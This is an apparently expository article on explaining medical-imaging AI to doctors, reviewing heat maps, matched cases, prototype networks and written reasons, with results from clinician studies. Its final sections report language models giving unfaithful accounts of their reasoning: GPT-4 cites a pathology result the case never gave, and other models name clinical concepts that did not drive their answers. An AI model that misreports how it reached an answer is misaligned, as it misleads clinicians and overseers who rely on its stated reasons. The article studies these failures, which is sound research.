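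Ten factors can enter in more than three million orders, so the software usually approximates the average. The doctor sees a bar chart with one bar per factor. Bars for factors that lowered the risk point in the opposite direction from those that raised it, so the chart keeps the kind of evidence that Grad-CAM deletes.

The bars show how much each measurement contributed to the model's prediction, so a 16-point bar for lactate doesn't mean that lowering the lactate would cut the patient's risk by 16 points. When two measurements tend to rise together, as creatinine and urea do in kidney failure, the way credit is split between them can be fairly arbitrary. The bars also depend on the comparison group. The same model would give the same 80-year-old different bars if the comparison were with the average patient in intensive care.

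### Does the map depend on the model?

A heat map can look sensible and still have little to do with the network it is supposed to explain. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests for this problem. One replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. If the heat map stays the same, it can't have depended on what the network had learned.

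In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. The network memorised the shuffled labels well enough to exceed 95% accuracy on its training images, but it did no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They give the medical analogy that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations did not change, one could learn nothing from them about how scans relate to diagnoses.

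Grad-CAM and maps made directly from the gradients passed both tests. Guided Grad-CAM failed. Its maps looked sharper and more convincing than Grad-CAM's, but they were less informative because they hardly changed even when the network's weights were random. Maps from guided backpropagation, the method that supplies Guided Grad-CAM's fine detail, hardly changed either.

Some methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one. Its numbers changed as soon as the top layers were randomized, because positive and negative values switched places, but the outline of a bird remained visible long after that. Adebayo and colleagues also ran a simple edge detector, which traces outlines without a neural network, and its pictures were strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. A radiologist who sees the border of the heart neatly traced in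 a heat map may therefore be looking at a property of the X-ray rather than of the model.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of these tests depend on the images used. If a photograph contains only a bird, almost any map will highlight the bird, whatever the network has learned. The paper therefore used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the tests. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation but does little to help doctors, who don't know which parts of an X-ray the network actually used. Passing also shows only that a map responds to the network, not that it describes the network accurately.

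### Does the map mark the disease?

Another approach is to check whether the map marks the place where a radiologist sees the abnormality. By 2022, researchers had tested seven saliency methods this way on chest X-rays, with ten findings such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and three others outlined it again to show how closely people match that reference. The main score was intersection over union, the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. Two outlines of 10 cm² that share 5 cm² score 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33.

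Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference was on average 24% lower than that of the second group of radiologists. It did 29% worse than they did on a more lenient test, in which the hottest point of the map only had to fall inside the outline. The gap was widest for small or irregular findings, as expected from the coarse grid, and for lung lesions the overlap was 76% lower. For collapsed lung tissue and consolidation, Grad-CAM overlapped better with the reference than the radiologists did.

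The most puzzling result concerned support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. The network detected them very well. Given one X-ray with a device and one without, it scored the one with the device higher about 97% of the time. Yet the hottest point of the heat map lay on the device in only 36% of cases. Grad-CAM may have put the heat in the wrong place, which would be a fault in the explanation, or the network may have recognised patients with devices by something else in the image, which would be a fault in the model. The heat map looks the same in both cases.

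The maps also matched the reference better when the network was more confident, although the correlation was modest (0.29). If this holds in practice, the maps will tend to be worse when the network is less confident, which is when doctors need them most.

More recent work in pathology suggests that different methods are good at different things. Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026) summarises a comparison of four methods on three networks used to detect cancer in tissue images. The study used 220,026 image patches and compared the explanations with 2,847 annotations by expert pathologists. Grad-CAM++, a later version of Grad-CAM, matched the annotations best, with an average overlap of 0.52. A variant of LIME, which hides parts of an image at random and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions, reached an overlap of 0.44. SHAP, which can be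 applied to images by treating each region as a factor, did best on a faithfulness test that alters the most important regions.

Agreement with pathologists measures only plausibility, and the faithfulness score may favour SHAP, because SHAP is built on the effects of removing parts of the input and the test works in a similar way. In the comparison, explanations from more accurate models also matched the pathologists better (a correlation of 0.81). Some of a saliency method's apparent quality may therefore reflect the quality of the network.

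Yesil Science concludes that no single tool can both look right to experts and be true to the model, which is a lot to infer from one dataset. It recommends that clinicians use Grad-CAM++, the more convincing tool, for daily work and that auditors use SHAP, which is more faithful to the model. But clinicians are the ones who could make a wrong diagnosis because of a convincing but unfaithful map.

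### Arrows on chest X-rays

None of these tests involved a doctor making a diagnosis. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested doctors' diagnoses in the ideal case, where both the advice and the marks on the image are correct. The 223 participants were 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in doing so. Each reviewed eight patients' X-rays, with written findings and a suggested diagnosis for each. For half the patients, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area on which the diagnosis was based. A senior radiologist prepared all the advice and arrows, but about half the participants were told that the advice came from an AI and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist.

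Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the physicians who were not radiologists. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which could be chance. They had less room to improve because they were already doing well, but the arrows seemed to help them considerably on the hardest case. With arrows and advice labelled as AI, the non-radiologists were right 86.8% of the time, nearly as often as radiologists who had advice labelled as human and no arrows (88.0%). The arrows barely changed either group's confidence.

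The advice was always right, so physicians who agreed with it were always correct. The results therefore can't show whether the arrows helped physicians see the abnormality or only made them more likely to accept the advice. Gaube and colleagues deliberately used only correct advice. They expect that their participants would have accepted wrong advice too, since physicians in an earlier experiment with the same X-rays often did.

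The benefit of the arrows is also less certain for AI advice. In the statistical model, arrows multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.3 when participants believed the advice came from a human. For advice labelled as AI, the estimated factor is 2.3 × 0.57, or about 1.3. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, so the arrows may work equally well with both labels, or may add little to AI advice.

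### Annotated brain scans

A later trial included wrong advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 participants to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each participant read the scans in three sessions, in random order: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists, 75 were other physicians or trainees, and the AI was right in 80% of cases.

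When the AI was right, its annotated advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. That would raise the accuracy of someone who gets 80% of scans right unaided to about 88%. The figure combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations, so it doesn't isolate what the annotations added. Better evidence for the annotations is that they reduced underreliance, most clearly on difficult scans that showed a bleed. Participants, especially the less experienced ones, also rated annotated advice as slightly more useful than the prediction alone. Readings with correct annotated advice were only 1.8 seconds shorter than readings without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

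Participants lost more accuracy overall by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice. This may be partly because an AI that is right on 40 of 50 scans gives them 40 chances to reject correct advice and only 10 to follow wrong advice. The factor of 1.84 covers only correct advice, so it doesn't indicate whether the annotations also made false warnings more persuasive. Gaube and colleagues conclude that reducing underreliance will take more than current explanations.

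Arrows and annotations in experiments like these may also be tidier than the heat maps of a real saliency method. The 35 neurosurgeons saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from many slightly altered copies of an image to reduce visual noise. Their accuracy rose by only 0.8 points when they saw a map in addition to the prediction.

### Can heat maps protect doctors from a biased model?

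A saliency map ought to be most useful when a model relies on something irrelevant to the diagnosis, because a faithful map would show it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with deliberately biased models in a 2023 *JAMA* study. PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that they randomised clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states to see six AI predictions with or without explanations. The explanations were heat maps on the patients' chest X-rays.

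All the patients had acute respiratory failure. For each one, the clinicians assessed three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They began with two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73%, as The Hospitalist reports. Then came the six with AI, some from standard models and some from biased ones, and a last patient with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) gives the two largest changes from the baseline, a gain of 4.4 points and a loss of 11.3. The full comparison is as follows:

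| Change in accuracy from the baseline | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians who saw a biased model's predictions with heat maps still lost 9.1 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy. Those who saw the predictions without heat maps lost about two points more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The standard models improved accuracy slightly, and most of that improvement came from the predictions rather than the heat maps.

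The maps failed even though they showed the bias. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes heat maps that plainly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. By the definitions used earlier, these explanations were faithful and implausible, a combination that should put a doctor on guard. But to benefit from it, a clinician has to notice that the red area is in the wrong place, conclude that the model used a shortcut, and set aside an answer she has already read. She may fail at any of these steps, particularly if she has never seen a biased model or assumes that the AI has detected something she can't see.

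The result is limited because the clinicians worked through prepared cases online and saw only a handful of predictions, too few to learn how a model tends to behave. Training in how to read the maps might have helped. Still, hospitals that buy such systems can't rely on their doctors to recognize a biased model from its heat maps.

### Whether validation should come first

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that explanations of this kind give false reassurance, and that validating models thoroughly should come first. A heat map leaves the doctor to work out why the marked area mattered. If the red patch covers the suspicious part of the lung, she will tend to assume that the model relied on the same signs she sees, and trust it more, though the map could look the same if the model had used a shortcut. She needs to know how often the model is right for patients like hers. Testing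 it on such patients, including patients from other hospitals, measures that directly. Doctors accept many drugs on the same basis. They prescribed lithium for decades with only a rough idea of how it works, because trials had shown that it was effective.

Later evidence mostly supports this view for individual diagnoses, though heat maps may not be the worst form of explanation. Kayser and colleagues found that written explanations led to overreliance.

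Validation produces averages, which a doctor can't use to decide which predictions to doubt. A heat map would be an improvement only if doctors could use it for this. In the study of biased models, the maps showed clinicians what was wrong with individual predictions, but the clinicians' accuracy still fell.

The better objection is that validation can miss a shortcut that works equally well in every hospital where the model is tested. A model that relies on surgeons' ink will pass every test on photographs of moles that doctors have marked, and fail when patients photograph their own moles at home. A saliency map could reveal this reliance beforehand. Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM helped them identify bias in a dataset and build a model that generalised better. In another experiment, untrained people used the maps to tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both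 made the same predictions. This second result is harder to interpret because those people saw Guided Grad-CAM, the variant that later failed the randomisation tests.

These uses are for people who build and audit models. An engineer can look at hundreds of maps, notice that the red patch keeps falling on ink, and test whether the model relies on the ink by erasing it and running the model again. A doctor sees one map, often under time pressure, and can't rerun the model. An auditor might not need heat maps to catch the model that reacted to old age, since comparing its predictions for patients over 80 with and without pneumonia would show that it gave both groups high scores.

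## Matched cases from the training data

Unlike a heat map, matched cases let a doctor compare the new patient with others, which is how doctors often reason. What the doctor can learn about the model depends on how the software picks the cases and whether it can pick ones whose labels differ from the prediction.

### How the software finds similar cases

The search begins by turning each image into a vector, a list of numbers. A neural network that classifies moles produces this vector just before its final step. Engineers run every training photograph through the network and store its vector with the patient's diagnosis. When a new photograph arrives, the software computes its vector and displays the training photographs with the closest vectors.

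A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers at position i in the two lists, and ‖a‖ is the length of vector a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Real vectors often have more than a hundred numbers, but this example uses two. If the new photograph has the vector (4, 3) and a stored melanoma has (3, 4), both have length 5, and their similarity is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. A stored nevus at (0, 5) scores 15 ÷ 25, or 0.60. Some systems instead use the straight-line distance between the vectors, which gives the same ranking if all the vectors have the same length.

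### What a filter by diagnosis hides

Suppose the model has predicted melanoma and the display has room for five cases. These are the eight closest in the database:

| Rank | Similarity | Diagnosis | Shown without a filter | Shown with a melanoma filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | Melanoma | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.94 | Nevus | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.93 | Melanoma | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.91 | Nevus | Yes | No |
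| 5 | 0.90 | Melanoma | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.88 | Nevus | No | No |
| 7 | 0.84 | Melanoma | No | Yes |
| 8 | 0.79 | Melanoma | No | Yes |

Without a filter, the doctor sees three melanomas and two nevi, and learns that harmless moles can look much like this one. Many systems search only among cases with the predicted diagnosis, as Xu and colleagues did in their skin experiment. For the same photograph, the doctor then sees five melanomas if the model predicts melanoma and five nevi if it predicts nevus. Because the labels always match the prediction, they can't alert her that it may be wrong.

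She can still notice if the five melanomas don't look much like her patient's mole. But a large database will nearly always contain a few melanomas that resemble it, whatever the right diagnosis is.

An unfiltered display has weaknesses too. Five neighbours are a small sample, and the number that are melanomas depends on the database. Melanomas are more common in a cancer centre's archive than among a family doctor's patients, so more of them will appear among the neighbours. The neighbours are also not independent evidence if their vectors come from the classifier. Training pushes photographs that the network classifies as melanomas close together, so when the network is confidently wrong, all five neighbours may well support the mistake.

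A third arrangement shows the closest case from each diagnosis and leaves the doctor to judge which is more like her patient. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) compared this with a choice slanted towards the model's prediction. Lay people sorted chest X-rays into normal and pneumonia with the help of one example of each, without seeing the model's prediction. They were right 63.8% of the time when both examples were the closest of their kind, and 77.0% when the researchers kept the closest example of the predicted class but replaced the other with the least similar one in the database.

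The swap pushed people towards the model's answer, which was right on 97.3% of X-rays. On the rest, the swap would push them towards a mistake. Liu and colleagues used the slanted version only to test their method, and they advise against using it in practice. The result shows how strongly the choice of examples can steer people, even when nobody tells them the model's answer.

Some designs deliberately include opposing evidence. *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021) describes a display that pairs images the model classifies like the new lesion with images it classifies differently. In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (2019), Cai, Reif and colleagues studied what pathologists need from an image search. The pathologists also wanted to see the most similar images from other diagnoses, to make sure they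 had not missed a diagnosis.

### Similar cases, prototypes and influential cases

The similarity search that finds matched cases runs after the prediction and plays no part in it. The matches are therefore not "the cases the model based its decision on", although people often describe them that way. The vectors used in the search may even come from a different network. Cai and colleagues used a general-purpose image network that did not diagnose anything, so its neighbours could help a pathologist think but could not explain a prediction.

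Prototypes are examples that the model does use. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, a network that classifies an image by comparing its parts with parts of training images. They demonstrated it on photographs of birds. The network turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, one for each patch, and learns ten prototype vectors for each species. For each prototype, it finds the closest patch in the new photograph and turns the squared distance d² into a similarity score:

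s = log((d² + 1) ÷ (d² + ε))

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 0.02 gives a score of about 3.9, and 0.3 gives about 1.5. For each bird, the network multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up. Similarity to a sparrow's prototypes generally raises that sparrow's total and lowers the totals for other birds. Softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

During training, the software replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a real training image of the same species, so every prototype can be shown as a picture. In one example, a bird's head scored 3.95 for similarity to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and 1.45 for similarity to that of a Brewer's sparrow. The software used both scores to make its prediction, whereas heat maps and similarity searches cannot provide comparisons that went into the prediction. The review *Transparency of Deep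 Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) reports that researchers have since applied such networks to Alzheimer's disease and to pneumonia and COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and that these networks are harder to train than ordinary ones.

Influential cases are the training cases that contributed most to a model's prediction. The direct way to find them is to retrain the model without one case and see how the prediction changes. If the predicted probability of melanoma drops from 80% to 74% without a certain photograph, that photograph contributed six percentage points. Testing 10,000 photographs this way would take 10,000 training runs, so engineers use influence functions, which estimate the change using the trained model's gradients.

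The most similar training case may have almost no influence on the network's prediction, because the network learned the same thing from dozens of others. A photograph that looks quite different may have a lot of influence, for instance if it shows a nevus mislabelled as melanoma. An engineer looking for errors in the training data would want to see that photograph, but a doctor would probably find it baffling.

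### Close for the model, different for a doctor

Two images whose vectors are close together may not look alike to a person, and if they do, the resemblance may not be medically relevant. A classifier trained to separate melanomas from nevi isn't specifically trained to place melanomas with the same irregular border close together.

Liu and colleagues found that lay people read 63.8% of chest X-rays correctly when shown the classifier's own nearest neighbours and 65.9% when shown examples drawn at random from each class, so the similarity search was no better than random selection. It was clearly worse on photographs of butterflies and moths, where people scored 60.5% with nearest neighbours and 77.5% with random examples. The classifiers were over 97% accurate on both tasks.

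The researchers then asked 100 people 20 questions each about which of two X-rays looked more like a third, and trained a network on both these answers and the diagnoses. The matches it chose raised accuracy on the X-rays to 79.1%. Using the same network to predict and to find matches is important because a separate network trained only to find look-alikes would give convincing matches that had nothing to do with the prediction, which Liu and colleagues call persuasion rather than justification. However, the similarity judgements came from people with no medical training, and a radiologist might consider different X-rays alike.

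Prototype networks have the same problem, even though their comparisons are part of the prediction. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that "this looks like that" explains something only if the network's measure of similarity agrees with a person's. Again using photographs of birds, they produced cases where the network matched things that look different to people, and cases where it failed to match things that look alike.

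In one experiment, a network correctly matched a bird's head to a prototype of a head. After researchers added noise too faint for people to see, the network matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher score, and still named the right species. On 200 correctly classified photographs, they could move at least one of the five strongest matches in 93% to 99.5% of cases, depending on the network. A special form of training cut this rate to about 30%, but also lowered the networks' accuracy by around 20 points. Such noise has to be carefully calculated, so it is unlikely to occur by accident in a clinic.

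Their other experiment is more worrying for hospitals. They compressed the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, a barely visible change that might also occur when data come from several sources. The trained networks scored 80% to 82% on test photographs compressed in the same way, but only 45% to 50% on the originals, where their similarity scores also dropped sharply. The networks had learned to rely on traces of the compression, and the prototype display did not show this.

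Suppose a hospital's melanoma photographs came from a clinic that compresses its files and its nevus photographs from one that doesn't. The model could match two images by their compression, but a doctor shown two dark patches with ragged edges would naturally assume it had matched them by their edges. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on both compressed and uncompressed versions of all the images largely restored accuracy, but an engineer has to know about the problem to apply the remedy. The researchers consider the risk greater in medical imaging than with birds, where anyone can see that a stomach has been wrongly matched to a head.

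### Clinicians with a prototype network

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, gave a real prototype network to ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers. The clinicians had to estimate how far along a pregnancy was by looking at an ultrasound image of the fetal head. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result in a chart, so none of them had trained to make the estimate by eye.

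Each clinician made estimates from 65 images, first unaided, then with the model's estimate, then with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation highlighted parts of the scan and the parts of training images they resembled. The network had 65 prototypes, too many to display, so the researchers simplified it until the four prototypes shown accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average.

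| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 days |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| With the estimate and prototypes | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The model's estimate helped clinicians a great deal. Their further improvement with prototypes was not statistically significant, and it could be due to practice because the stages always came in the same order. They would have done even better if they had always used the model's estimate.

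Results also varied widely between clinicians. With prototypes, six became more accurate, two of them by 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, one by 4.6 days. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but experience, age and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would. One participant wrote that the highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the scan, and another could not see why the examples came from quite different stages of pregnancy. The examples were mixed because the researchers had let each prototype count towards several gestational age ranges, since a feature of the skull may be useful at more than one age.

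### A box on the X-ray or a typical example

The largest direct comparison of matched cases with marks on the image is a study led by Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood, published in *Radiology* in 2024. According to the Radiological Society of North America's summary, *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, the study's 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Three quarters of them were residents.

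Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays. For each one, they read a short history and opened the X-ray, then saw advice from a simulated AI, which they could accept, modify or reject. The advice was right for six cases and wrong for two, chosen at random. Each piece of advice came with a random confidence score between 65% and 94%.

About half the physicians saw a box around the area that supported the diagnosis. The others saw a second X-ray, a typical example of the diagnosis the AI had suggested, with a note that the AI had found the two X-rays similar. The example always had the suggested diagnosis, so it worked like a search limited to that diagnosis, with a single result.

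| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes led to more correct diagnoses when the advice was right, and physicians spent less time on the advice. The 2.5-point difference with wrong advice could easily be due to chance. Even if a difference of that size is real, boxes would be the worse choice only if the AI were wrong in more than three out of four cases.

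Two of the eight X-rays account for much of the gap. When the advice was correct, physicians identified a rib fracture 64% of the time with a box and 46% with an example, and a hiatus hernia 97% of the time with a box and 80% with an example. Across the other six cases, the difference was 3.7 percentage points, compared with 7.5 across all eight. It makes sense that boxes would help more with a fracture, because an example from another patient shows what a fracture looks like, but the physician still has to find the one in this patient's X-ray.

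The researchers also calculated "simple trust", which is roughly how far physicians' diagnoses agreed with the advice, divided by the time they took. Someone who agrees after 10 seconds scores twice as high as someone who agrees after 20. Simple trust was higher with boxes than with examples, whether the advice was right or wrong. RSNA presents this as a sign that physicians may rely too much on AI that points to a specific area. The measure can't establish that by itself, because looking at a box takes less time than looking at a second X-ray, so the score would favour boxes even if physicians checked both equally well. The two groups also made about the same number of mistakes when the advice was wrong.

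The value of the box also depended on the confidence score and on whether the reader was a radiologist. When the advice was right, radiologists did better with boxes than with examples only if the AI's confidence was low (65% to 79%), while the other physicians did so only if it was high (80% to 94%). The researchers suggest that non-radiologists were especially swayed by high-confidence advice with a box, and that radiologists were especially sceptical of low-confidence advice with an example. But at low confidence the boxes were also looser and the examples less typical, so it is impossible to tell whether the score or the images caused the pattern.

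Radiologists drew the boxes and chose the examples, so the study compares good versions of both displays. The examples a real network selects could be much odder, as the sonographers found.

No group received the advice without an explanation, so it is unclear whether the boxes helped or the examples did harm. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, adding arrows to correct advice raised accuracy by about three to six points. If the boxes had a similar effect, the typical example added nothing or lowered accuracy. That would fit the skin study by Tschandl and colleagues, in which retrieved images did not improve diagnoses, but the inference is rough because it compares different experiments.

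### Examples that show where the AI went wrong

Outside medicine, a small study by Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found the opposite. Most of its 26 participants had technical jobs. Half judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant made 16 decisions alone and then saw the same 16 cases with AI predictions, ten of which were correct. Eight of the cases came with feature weights, shown as bars or highlighted words, and the other eight came with the two most similar training cases.

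| | Alone | AI with feature weights | AI with similar cases | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

People clearly beat both their own unaided score and the AI's only when they saw similar cases. With feature weights, they did worse than they had alone on the cases the AI got wrong. With similar cases, they did about as well as they had alone on those cases, and better on the ones the AI got right.

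Unlike the typical X-ray, the display showed both the true answer and the AI's prediction for each similar case, and the search did not filter by label. People could therefore see when the AI had failed on cases like the present one. The AI was wrong about the present case in 78 decisions. In 23 of these, it had also been wrong on both similar cases, and people reached the correct answer in 20 of the 23. In another 33, it had been right on both similar cases, and people reached the correct answer in only 9. When the AI was right about the present case, the display never showed two failures.

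Showing matched cases is close to showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases, which Behzad and colleagues tested as a percentage, except that here the sample is two cases and people can judge for themselves how similar they are. Copying the true answer of the nearest case would have given only 60% to 63% accuracy, so people must have done more than copy. Some learned from the examples which details mattered, such as the kind of art venue that professors mention in their biographies.

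Chen and colleagues call their numerical results exploratory and ask readers to look at the trends rather than the significance tests. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) nevertheless uses these results as the human standard for testing whether language models can stand in for study participants. The improvement over working alone also combines the effects of the examples, the predictions and seeing each case again. When people were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer less often with similar cases than with feature weights (58% against 72% for professions).

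Salaries are also easier to compare than X-rays. Anyone can see that one engineer is 20 years older than another, but a physician comparing two chest X-rays has to work out which of many differences matter, and one typical example gives her little help. The conflicting results may therefore reflect the task and the labels shown as much as matched cases in general.

### Letting pathologists steer the search

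Doctors may get more from matched cases if they can say what kind of similarity they need. Cai and colleagues built SMILY, a tool that pathologists used to search for images similar to a microscope image of tissue. It returned images from past patients with their diagnoses but made no prediction. Pathologists could crop the image to one gland, choose results and ask for more like them, or move a slider to get more or less of a feature such as fused glands, which help to distinguish grades of prostate cancer.

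The slider works by changing the vector. Pathologists first mark images that contain fused glands, and the software finds the direction that separates these vectors from the rest. Moving the slider adds part of that direction, v, to the vector of the patient's image, q:

q′ = q + 0.5 × v

The software then looks for the nearest neighbours of q′. About 20 marked images were enough to find a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the one learned from all the available labels. *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models with Quantitative Skin Attributes* (2025) describes a similar approach in dermatology, a search for skin images that match in a measurable attribute as well as in general appearance.

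Twelve pathologists used SMILY on three difficult prostate images and an ordinary similarity search on three others. On seven-point scales, they rated SMILY's results more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7) and the system more capable (6.0 against 4.7), and they were much more willing to use it in practice (5.6 against 2.7). Their diagnoses were no more accurate with SMILY, and they were no more confident in them. With 36 diagnoses for each tool, the study could have detected only a very large difference. Both tools showed matched cases, so the study didn't test whether matched cases are better than none.

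The pathologists used the controls in a way the designers had not planned. When the results looked strange, they cropped out the part of the image they suspected and searched again, to find out whether the search had gone wrong or had picked up something they had missed. This resembles the engineer's test of erasing the ink and rerunning the model.

The pathologists also used the search to check a diagnosis they had in mind, and felt reassured when each adjustment brought up more images with that diagnosis. Cai and colleagues warn that this could cause confirmation bias. A pathologist who keeps adjusting the search until most results have the grade she expected will see much the same one-sided set of images as if she had filtered by diagnosis.

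## Generated text: written reasons for a diagnosis

A written reason names the feature that supposedly mattered, unlike a heat map or a matched case. That feature may or may not have influenced the prediction, depending on how the software produced the sentence.

### Reasons learned from radiology reports

Radiologists often justify a diagnosis in the same sentence that states it. "Patchy shadowing at the base of the right lung, probably pneumonia" contains a finding and the conclusion it supports. Engineers can collect thousands of such sentences with the X-rays they describe and train a network to write similar ones. Given a new X-ray, one part of the network predicts a label, such as pneumonia. Another part uses the label and the features extracted from the image to write a sentence one word at a time.

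The part of the network that writes the explanation is trained to match what a radiologist wrote, regardless of what led to the label. Suppose the network recognises a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. Radiologists don't cite the drain as a reason for the diagnosis, so the training sentences don't either, and the generated text will probably mention the visible edge of the lung instead. The network produces both the label and the text from the same set of image features, so the text is more likely than a stock phrase to fit the particular X-ray. But the two parts of the network can rely on different features within that set, and the doctor can't see which.

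### Reasons for another model's prediction

In the skin experiment by Xu, Hu and colleagues, GPT-4V saw only the photograph and the diagnosis, so its text can't reveal anything about how the network reached the prediction. GPT-4V would have received the same input whether the network had relied on surgeons' ink or on the mole's colour.

The text can still list visible features that fit the diagnosis, which the doctor can look for in the photograph. But the selection is one-sided, as it is with matched cases filtered by diagnosis. Many moles have features that support either answer, perhaps a slightly uneven colour for melanoma and a fairly smooth border for a nevus. A language model prompted to justify "melanoma" will mention the colour. Asking it for evidence against the diagnosis as well would probably make the text more useful, but not a more faithful account of how the diagnosis was reached.

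### Steps from the model that makes the diagnosis

A large language model can make a diagnosis and explain it in one answer. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next word from all the words before it. When prompted to reason step by step, it writes out steps called a chain of thought. If the steps come before the diagnosis, they become part of the input the model uses to produce it, so a mistake in a step can change the diagnosis, whereas text written to explain another model's prediction does not affect that prediction.

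The link makes faithfulness possible but doesn't guarantee it. The case description alone may determine the answer, in which case the model would give the same diagnosis whatever the steps contained. In their survey *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) consider it unclear whether models' outputs follow from the reasoning they display.

Sometimes the steps can't have contributed to the diagnosis, because the model writes them after it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-4, which was told to "diagnose the patient and explain step-by-step". The patient had a mass in one eye and many more in her liver. GPT-4's text opened with the diagnosis, a melanoma of the eye that had spread, and then listed the findings it was supposedly based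 on. One item was headed "Pathological Confirmation", although the case description said only that surgeons had removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue, and gave no result for that tissue.

### Do the stated reasons affect the answer?

Researchers test a written reason by changing something in the question or the text and checking whether the answer changes. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) did this with six language models and 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered and named five clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer.

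One question described a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, whose mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol misuse. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and chose low parathyroid hormone as the likeliest test result. It cited the jaw and palate defects and the mother's substance use in its explanation, but its answer stayed the same when the researchers removed either from the question. When they removed the heart defect, it chose a sign of a blocked bowel instead. The heart defect was one of three concepts, out of five, that counted towards the model's score. The other two were DiGeorge syndrome and the hormone deficiency, which are conclusions rather than facts about the baby, so it's unclear what the researchers removed to test them.

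The 23.3% probably understates how many of the cited concepts the models used. A patient with a fever, a cough and a shadow on the lung probably has pneumonia even if the notes leave out the cough. A model that used all three signs might keep its answer when any one was removed, and would then score zero. This may also explain why removals changed 21.2% of correct answers but 39.8% of incorrect ones, since easy questions tend to contain several clues that point to the same answer. Bolla and colleagues suspect another explanation, that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards.

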